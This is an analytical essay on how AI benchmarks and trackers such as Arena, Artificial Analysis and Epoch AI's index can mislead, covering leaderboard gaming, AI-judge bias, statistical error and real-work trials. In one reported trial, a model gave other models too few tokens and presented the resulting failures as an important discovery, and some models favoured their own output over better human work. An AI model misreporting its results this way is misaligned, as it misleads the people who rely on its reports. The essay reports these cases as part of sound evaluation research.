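New votes also remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by chance, so visitors may really have preferred one of them. Arena thinks it is good that developers can find the versions visitors prefer. This helps a buyer who wants what Arena's visitors want, but a version chosen for its Arena score may not be the best for other purposes.

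Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this issue. He argued that letting companies hide their weaker results encourages them to game the ranking and hides how well they usually do. Several of the critics have a stake in the ranking because they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. The critics began their study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting fewer votes than its rivals.

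Arena's April 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions of a model privately, and only the developer sees the results. If the developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes correct for a version that scored well by luck in private testing, but developers can still choose the version that does best on Arena.

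### Training for the test

A developer can raise a score without leaked questions by training on similar ones, much as browser engineers tuned their engines to Octane. The Llama 4 model that did so well on Arena was an "experimental" version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and said it would add the downloadable version to the ranking.

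Singh and colleagues measured how much such training can achieve by training a small model three times with different amounts of data from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena's visitors, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The ArenaHard score is the share of comparisons won against a model from Meta.

| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard | MMLU |
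|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled on the test it had trained for, while its general knowledge got slightly worse. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's. But models trained specifically for one of the two could well break that agreement, so the table is better evidence about fixed tests than about live voting.

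Live voting has this problem too, because visitors repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Companies with more models on Arena see more of these prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%.

### When AI grades AI

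Benchmarks of office work or long written answers need a grader, and human graders are slow and expensive. Trackers therefore use AI models as judges, but a judge may make mistakes or give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

Grading mistakes alone can change a ranking. Researchers who cleaned up a set of hard mathematics problems had two AI judges grade the same answers from five models. The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their order. When people checked a sample of the judges' disagreements on sound questions, one judge was wrong in 96% of them. The judges also disagreed more often on harder problems, which are the ones that separate the best models.

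To limit favouritism, Artificial Analysis uses three judges for AA-Briefcase, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It draws one of them for each decision rather than having them vote together, so a biased judge affects a third of the comparisons.

Suppose each judge picks its own company's model in 60% of comparisons with an equally good rival. With a single judge, that model would gain about 70 rating points. With the panel, the biases cancel out when the three companies' models are compared with each other. Against an equally good model from any other company, each of the three would still win about 53% of the time, an advantage of about 23 points. On the scale Artificial Analysis uses, 23 points add less than 0.2 to the Intelligence Index. The panel therefore removes most of the bias, but the rest always favours the same three companies.

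But the panel grades only 15% of the index. A single OpenAI model grades another 45%, made up of GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. In the last two, the judge mostly compares answers with a key, which leaves little room for its preferences. FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which make up 20% of the index, have longer lists of criteria and leave more room for them. In GDP.pdf, the judge isn't told which model wrote the answer, though it might still recognise a familiar style. Software tests or a grading server mark the remaining 40%. These avoid this kind of bias but can have the faults found in SWE-bench.

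### Chance on a test with 66 tasks

Some of the difference between two scores is luck, especially on small tests. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of a single run is √(0.25/66), or about 6 points. Roughly two-thirds of such runs would score between 44% and 56%, and one in 20 would score below 38% or above 62%.

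Artificial Analysis runs the test three times and averages the results. How much this helps depends on why the model fails. If the model has an even chance of solving each task, more runs make the average more accurate. But if it always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, every run gives the same score, so repeating the test adds nothing. The only source of chance is then which 66 tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

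| How the model does on the 66 tasks | 1 run | 3 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance on every task | 6.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| A third always solved, a third never, a third at 50% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Half always solved, half never | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The figures are standard errors, in percentage points, for estimating how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. In the middle row, which is probably the most realistic, tripling the cost of the test removes less than a point of error. Adding tasks would help more, since using 264 tasks instead of 66 would halve all the figures in the first two columns.

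Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier, because an unlucky choice of hard tasks lowers both scores. Repeated runs are more useful for such comparisons, but they can't correct errors caused by a wrong answer key or by solutions that were in a model's training data.

### Which errors cancel out

Combining tests has a similar limit. Suppose each of *n* equally weighted tests has an independent error of typical size *σ*, and all of them share an error of typical size *τ*. The typical error of the average is

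√(*σ*²/*n* + *τ*²)

With *σ* = 6 and *τ* = 3, a single test has an error of 6.7 points. Nine tests bring that down to 3.6 and 36 tests to 3.2, but no number of tests can bring it below 3.

Luck in the choice of tasks, one-off harness problems, and the effects of unrelated answer-key mistakes on comparisons between models are mostly independent from one test to the next. But a developer that trains for all the popular benchmarks, or reports only its best results everywhere, raises its models' scores on every test in the average. An AI judge that gives higher scores to the developer's style has a similar effect if it grades several of the tests. In January 2026, the three leading companies were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, so a 3-point advantage across the tests would have been enough to decide first place.

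Errors that affect all models equally don't change their ranking, but they still make an average of the tests misleading as a measure of how close we are. If errors capped the score on every test in an index at 85%, readers would think that a model that did everything right still had 15% of the work left.

### What the trackers do about it

Epoch AI protects its index against selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. It includes these results whether or not they are good for the developer. For its own runs, it uses consistent, documented settings, which also reduces differences between harnesses. Independent testing doesn't correct for models trained to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI admits that it may overestimate models optimised for benchmarks.

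Epoch AI has also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its results. Its scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison could therefore detect a gross exaggeration, but not one as small as the gap that often separates the leading models.

Artificial Analysis relies more on its private tests, whose questions developers can't just download. FrontierCode also uses a scanner to find attempts in which the model looked up the solution, and these score zero. But testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, which is also how developers collect prompts from Arena. Keeping the questions private therefore doesn't stop a developer from using them, though it would have to break its customers' trust to do so.

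Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, and the benchmark was in use for well over a year before Epoch AI corrected it. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development, also has exclusive access to some of the problems.

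## Does a higher score mean that AI can do the work?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key and no leaked questions can still measure something other than the work people have in mind. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The two models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have roughly equal scores there, but one beat the other by 17 points on the work tasks. Neither completed any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

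Trackers can also make AI look weaker than it is. In the same month, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and nobody could have predicted that from an index.

### What a score is evidence for

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have the same difficulty with "reasoning".

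How well a benchmark score supports a claim depends on the claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of how well a model solves problems of that kind. The same score is weaker evidence for the broader claim that a model is good at "logical reasoning", because the problems also require careful reading and arithmetic.

Researchers can check a test's validity by asking whether it covers all the important parts of an ability, or whether its scores predict later performance. They can also check that its results agree with other tests of the same ability and differ from tests of other abilities. AI benchmarks do rather poorly on this last check. In Epoch AI's comparison, benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more than benchmarks on different subjects, so a score on a mathematics benchmark may show little about mathematical ability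 in particular.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how researchers justify their tests. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

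| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used only artificial tasks | 29% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |

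Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Many benchmark makers also used whatever material was easy to get. The review gives the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles large ones.

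The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the shortage of real tasks is too large to be explained by a few disagreements between reviewers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Today's trackers use many of these, and some are more realistic than the academic ones.

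### From a test to a job

Unlike most exam questions, a manager's request often leaves out information needed to carry it out. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one set of tasks that freelancers assembled, with reviewers making sure that the instructions and materials were complete. This makes the test fairer, but it also means the test doesn't measure whether AI can notice what is missing and ask the right person for it, which is part of many jobs.

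APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, includes some of the messiness of real work, since models have to search through many irrelevant files. However, about 90% of the tasks end in a written answer instead of a finished file. Language models were also used to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how unrepresentative of actual work this made them.

Most benchmarks also reset after every task. If a model deletes the wrong folder, the folder is restored before the next task, whereas an employee who made the same mistake would have to look for a backup. The reset can also put models at a disadvantage, because they can't learn from a colleague's corrections as a new employee would.

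The recent ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the model must follow the organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. But each simulation covers only one day, and many of the consequences of bad work appear weeks later.

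Much work has no test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to a standard list of American occupations. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. Only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations did. Mercor sells services to AI developers and gains if they want more benchmarks, and it counted only public tests that aren't yet saturated. The uneven coverage is still believable, because checking a program is much easier than checking a conversation with a patient.

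Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that using benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs is like searching under a streetlight. Its main example is OpenAI's GDPval, for which hundreds of experts helped to build realistic tasks from across the economy. The essay calls GDPval one of the most expensive economics papers ever, but still considers the approach fundamentally flawed.

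### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's alternative was to test models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

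In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders applied the standards they would use for a colleague. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on the grading list, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November.

| Round | Model | ECI | Work tasks |
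|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October, the model with the lower index score did equally well at the work. In November, two models with similar index scores did very differently. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method between the rounds, so the scores in the ECI column are best compared within each month.

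The models did better on clearly defined parts of the work, such as coding and data analysis, than on parts that needed judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

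Such mistakes show why a model that gets 65% of the grading list right isn't 65% of the way to automating the work. The items it gets right may be the easy ones, and one serious error can make the rest useless. Hong and colleagues write that an editor would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it.

In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which casts doubt on benchmarks that use AI judges.

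### How much can 11 tasks show?

Eleven tasks give only a rough estimate of the gap between two models. Suppose the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead is a little more than twice that, so it is probably real, but the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

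"None on any task" also needs careful reading. A model that could meet the standard on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. Epoch AI had also dropped a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI removes each task that AI masters, the best models will keep failing everything that is left. This makes sense for a test of what AI can't do yet, but a reader who saw only the headline wouldn't learn that AI can usually do the dropped task.

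The tasks come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff set the standard. I would trust the result as a description of work there, but I would be much more careful about applying it to accountants' work.

Another recent test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance. Their company, SemiAnalysis, made the test with 14 specialist data firms. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Kan and colleagues thought it was bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Even a realistic test can therefore give a result that holds only for the work it covers.

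### Freelancers and programmers

The Remote Labor Index has a stricter rule than Epoch AI's grading list. It consists of whole projects from freelance platforms, each with the client's original brief and the work a freelancer delivered. People compare the AI's version with the freelancer's, and a project counts only if the AI's work meets a professional standard.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety reported a best result of 2.5% when they launched the index in late 2025. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best result was still below 5% in mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out.

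A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of these projects. The same model scored 57% in *A Definition of AGI*, and Dan Hendrycks worked on both measures. The two figures are compatible because the first counts finished projects and the second adds up scores for separate abilities. As with the all-or-nothing grading of GDP.pdf, a small gain on each requirement can mean many more finished projects. A very low score on this kind of test could therefore rise quickly, so a score of 2.5% doesn't mean that AI still has 97.5% of the way to go.

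METR's trials with programmers measure how much AI helps a person do the work, which is a different question. In the best-known trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

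Those programmers used models from early 2025, which are now very old. METR's later estimates are more favourable to AI, but some programmers in the follow-up no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. If they held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would understate the benefit. The most lasting result may be the gap between how long the programmers believed the tasks took and how long they actually took, since many companies judge AI tools by asking their staff.

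### A "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result reliably, ideally by computer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Research plans and advice are open-ended. The researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability.

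Differences in training are a good explanation for such a gap. Developers can let a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass a check. They can't do this nearly as well for a research plan, because nobody has a quick way to tell which plan was best. Tasks that are quick to check are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so trackers draw most of their tests from the kind of work at which AI improves fastest.

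Epoch AI's October round fits the claim, since AI did better on well-defined tasks. So does *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which concludes "No" from early evidence. Mollick (2026) is more impressed in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, so they are harder to describe and presumably harder to write a benchmark for.

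It is less clear that the gap is *growing*. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own work with AI, which failed every task. By November, the best model met 82% of the grading criteria on a larger set of tasks. It still hadn't produced work that Epoch AI would accept without changes, but AI is evidently getting better at open-ended work too.

Whether a gap grows can also depend on the scale. Suppose AI's score rises from 60% to 98% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 65% on open-ended ones. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 33. But if we convert the scores with the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, the gap nearly doubles, from 1.8 units to 3.3. So I think there is good evidence for a large gap, but that its growth is plausible but unproven.

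### What trackers miss

Public trackers mostly cover models that outsiders can use, but AI companies have stronger ones in development. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. The estimate comes from a social media post, so it is rough. A lead of that size would matter little to someone choosing a chatbot, but a government that learns about a dangerous ability only on release day may be nearly two months late.

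Saturation also hides progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series as the abstract puzzles. Latent Space gives almost the same figures. Even a model twice as good could gain at most two points on FrontierMath's hardest part and a tenth of a point on ARC-AGI-3.

What a high score means depends on how hard the test gets. In Epoch AI's test using the video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. At the hardest setting it won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Someone who saw only the first result would think AI had mastered the game, and would miss any progress from 17% towards 85%.

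Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case of trackers falling behind. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is correct.

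The ECI did show that AI was improving quickly. Nine days earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. But nobody could have worked out from that score that the Riemann hypothesis was within reach, because Epoch AI can estimate a test's difficulty only from models' results on it, and an unsolved problem has no such results.

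Benchmarks that test models working alone also leave out what they can do with a good mathematician. On FrontierMath, a model works alone within a limit of a million tokens. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not fit within that limit, and an expert, Levent Alpöge, guided the approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he had been more useful earlier.

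Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses a partial answer, a benchmark of real unsolved problems in mathematics. It can't saturate until AI solves research problems that people have tried and failed to solve. But it records a breakthrough only after the fact, and it helps only in fields where someone can recognise a correct answer.

### When one success is enough

Which of the two errors matters more depends largely on how cheaply someone can check the result. If a computer can check it, a model with a very low score may still be able to do the work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A benchmark would show 1%, and most readers would conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. But the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

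1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. That figure is optimistic because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that lacks the necessary idea may lack it every time. Still, the calculation shows how a model with a low average score can produce an impressive result.

When a person has to check the AI's work, the calculation also includes checking time. If a job takes *H* hours, checking takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*, then trying the AI first and redoing its failures takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average. That saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*. For a five-hour job that takes an hour to check, the AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time. If checking takes four hours, as it might for a subtle piece of research, the AI has to succeed more than 80% of the time. The required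 success rate is lower if someone can repair the AI's draft quickly, and higher if checking misses mistakes.

An employer considering job cuts should therefore worry most about scores that overstate AI. The right evidence is a trial on the company's own tasks, graded as it would grade its staff, that counts the time spent checking and fixing the AI's work. Epoch AI's two rounds show that even models that tie on a good index can perform very differently in such a trial. The risk is smaller for an employer who only wants to give staff a new tool, because they can quickly stop using it.

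For people who defend computer systems, scores that understate AI are more dangerous than scores that overstate it, because an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and needs only one success. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but that would not have been a good reason to delay an update.

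Governments risk both overreacting and underreacting. If they plan for mass unemployment because of an index score, they may spend money on a problem that arrives much later or in a different form. They may also be unprepared for what AI can do in cryptography or cybersecurity, where computers can check much of the work, if they take the failed office tasks as proof that AI is harmless. A finance ministry and a security agency could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about how urgently to act on the same model.

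## What would a better tracker look like?

A finance ministry and a security agency need to know different things about AI, and neither can learn them from a single number for general capability. A better tracker would address one question that somebody needs answered, with the criteria for a yes set in advance. It would also show how much the result would change if its makers had made different choices. Few AI trackers show this, although statisticians who rank countries have had detailed instructions for doing so since 2008.

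### Start with the question

The question on Are We Web Yet is narrow enough for volunteers to answer with a grade for each topic. Some people already ask equally narrow questions about AI. Optima, a tool from Artificial Analysis, lets customers build a benchmark for their own work. According to *Announcing Optima*, one early tester wanted to know which model could make a finance and accounting agent ten times cheaper "without a meaningful decrease in quality". The tester can answer that question after deciding how big a decrease is meaningful.

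Epoch AI's indices for single fields are a step in the same direction. Epoch AI gives a model a score in a field if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that aren't in the general index, so a model can have a cybersecurity score and no general one. Two benchmarks are little evidence to base a score on, but a security agency would still learn more from the cybersecurity index than from the general one.

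Many tracker makers start from the tests they already have. AGI.CLOCK, for instance, defines AGI by six existing benchmarks. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises people who build country rankings to decide what they want to measure before they look for data. It warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured".

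A tracker should publish the criteria for a milestone before the results are public, and a stunt shouldn't be enough to meet them. "AI publishes a book" would have been a poor choice. In 1984, a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* with a program called Racter as its author, but the odd stories and poems in it were interesting mainly because a computer had written them.

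### Dates, evidence and old versions

For each package, Are We Web Yet shows the latest version number, the download count and links to the documentation and source code. Visitors who point at the name also see when the package last changed. They can't tell from that date when the curators last reconsidered the topic's grade, which matters just as much. An AI tracker needs both dates, along with the exact model and settings, because a six-month-old result may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

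Artificial Analysis's public changelog does much of this. Its entries for 7 September 2026 include a new version of the index, an article explaining the changes and a newly tested model. The company also keeps old announcements online. The launch article for its Cyber Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has a note that the results date from the launch, with a link to the live ones. Readers can therefore find out when a version break happened, though they still have to join the two series themselves.

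People who lose interest in a tracker rarely come back to mark it as abandoned, so the software could do it for them. For example, if nobody had confirmed an entry for 90 days, the page could replace the verdict with the date of the last check.

### Parts that measure different things

A composite score is easier to interpret when the benchmark scores behind it are shown too. Epoch AI's page has a chart that shows the score to expect on each benchmark for a given ECI value, with models' actual scores plotted as dots. Readers can see how far individual models differ from the expected scores.

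A long list of parts can still contain little information. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the six benchmarks on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated how many independent things a set of tests measures with

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σ *λ*ᵢ²

where *λ*ᵢ is the share of the variation that the *i*th principal component accounts for. If six components accounted for equal shares, the result would be 6. On this leaderboard, the first component accounts for 75.6%. If the other five shared the rest equally, the result would be 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7, which is also the figure Sha and Zhao report.

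The six columns therefore contain about as much independent information as two would. Sha and Zhao note that the measure can come out too low with so few tests, but the overlap is still clear. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96, so an average of all six nearly counts the same thing twice.

### What the handbook asks for

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, from defining the concept to presenting the results. The seventh is to test how much the ranking depends on the builder's choices. The handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries based on eight figures such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. These are some countries' places among 23, with equal weights throughout:

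| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Comparing countries in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |

South Korea had many patents but an internet figure of only 4.8, against Finland's 200.2. The geometric mean lowers the scores of countries with such uneven results, which probably explains most of South Korea's drop from 5th to 16th.

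The handbook's full test changes several choices at once. A computer builds the index thousands of times, each time picking at random:

- how to convert the figures to a common scale
- whether to leave out one of the eight
- which of three rules to use for combining them
- which of three methods to use for setting the weights
- which of 20 experts to ask for weights, if the method needs an expert

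This gives each country a range of ranks. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. The statisticians concluded that if experts really disagreed this much about how to build the index, it was not a robust measure of technology achievement.

Of the choices tested, the rule for combining the figures had the largest effect on its own, accounting for about 25% of the variation in how far countries moved in the ranking. Leaving out a figure accounted for 15%, and the conversion to a common scale for almost none. About half the variation came from combinations of choices, which changing one thing at a time would have missed. The ranking became much steadier when the statisticians fixed the combining rule in advance.

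The handbook states that this test can't make up for a poor definition of what the index is meant to measure, so a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing.

### Do AI trackers run this test?

Some recent benchmarks do a simple version of it. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running a store, normally gives business results 70% of the weight, reliability 20% and continuity 10%. It also publishes the scores under two other sets of weights. The last column here is calculated from the others:

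| Model | Normal weights | 50% business, 40% reliability | Business only | Reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 | 0.80 |

The top four of the seven models keep their places under all three sets of weights. They also rank in the same order on business and on reliability, so changing the balance between those two would not reorder them. Lower down, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability gets more than about half the weight of business. A shop owner can decide whether to give reliability that much weight.

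*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, tried several other sets of weights for its grading criteria, and no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

The Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse when Sha and Zhao gave its six benchmarks random weights. A different model came first 38% of the time. The usual leader ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark, so it was bound to lose first place whenever mathematics had a large weight. This test was harsher than the other two because random weights can be extreme and a leaderboard with thousands of models has many close rivals near the top.

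Epoch AI has tested some of the choices behind the ECI. Ho and colleagues changed the number of benchmarks a model needed for inclusion and got very similar results. They also tried a different curve. But the ECI's published intervals treat its 41 benchmarks as fixed, and the choice of benchmarks may matter more than the inclusion rule or the curve. Epoch AI publishes its code, so outsiders can check this by leaving out each benchmark in turn and recalculating the rankings. The original calculation took a few seconds, so all 41 alternative rankings could be ready within minutes, though the newer Bayesian method may take longer.

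Artificial Analysis publishes one total per model, using a single set of weights for its four categories. If each category could reasonably count for anything between 15% and 35%, Mistral Large 4's score of 26 would become a range from 22 to 30, because the model is much better at knowledge work than at science. A model with 26 in every category would stay at 26. Printing the range next to the score would take little space and would show buyers that Mistral Large 4's score depends heavily on what they need.

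### Who runs and pays for trackers

Testing models costs money, and the main trackers get it in different ways.

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, which cost small organisations $417 a month per seat, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. It also sells reports, advice and custom benchmarking, and invites AI labs to ask about private benchmarking and help with launches. Its policy is that providers can't pay for results, changes to its methods or a place on the site. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, though a lab can still be both a customer and the maker of a ranked model.

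The company also has outside investors, including Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article that calls the index "an important measuring stick", discloses that Andrew Ng has invested. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which published the article, so the disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give the praise.

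Artificial Analysis works with four partners on its Cyber Index, including IBM and NVIDIA, and uses some benchmarks that partners contributed. Companies like these know what defending a network involves, but they also develop AI models, and a company that contributes a test will usually know the questions.

Arena is a much larger business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) reports that investors had put $150 million into the company when it was called LMArena.

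Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and two of the paper's five authors work there. The index includes Google's models, but Epoch AI runs it independently and has full rights over it.

This affects how much readers have to take on trust, though none of it is evidence that anyone has altered a score. Readers can rerun Epoch AI's calculation, though not every test behind it. They can also recalculate the Artificial Analysis total from its parts, but they can't inspect its private tests. An outside auditor who could see the questions would partly make up for readers' lack of access.

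### An illustration: one job in place of AGI

For example, a page that follows these rules might replace "How close is AGI?" with "Can AI maintain a small web service for a month without help?"

The service might be a booking site for a tennis club, with one database and a few hundred users. "Without help" means nobody else touches the code, the server or the AI's instructions during the month. Users can still report problems, as they would to a human developer.

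| Part of the job | Evidence required | What counts as a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the site online | An outside monitor checks it every minute | More than 43 minutes offline (0.1% of the month) |
| Fixing faults | Testers send ten reports, some of them vague | Nobody can make a booking for a day |
| Security | A specialist tries known attacks | A serious known weakness stays open for three days |
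| Backups | Testers delete the database without warning | More than a day's bookings are gone for good |
| Handling requests | A tester poses as the owner and asks for users' details | The AI hands them over |
| Reporting | Testers compare the AI's monthly report with the logs | The report hides or denies a failure |

Before testing any AI, the page's makers would give the same job to experienced freelancers. If half of them failed on security, the limit would probably be too strict.

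Each part gets one of four grades:

- **Not shown:** there is no public evidence.
- **Shown once:** the AI got through one month without a serious failure in this part, and the logs are public.
- **Usually works:** it did so in at least 80% of 20 or more months.
- **Dependable:** it did so in 60 months out of 60.

An entry might read: "Backups: usually works. 17 of 20 months (95% interval: 62–97%). Tested October 2026. Model, settings and logs linked. Next check due January 2027."

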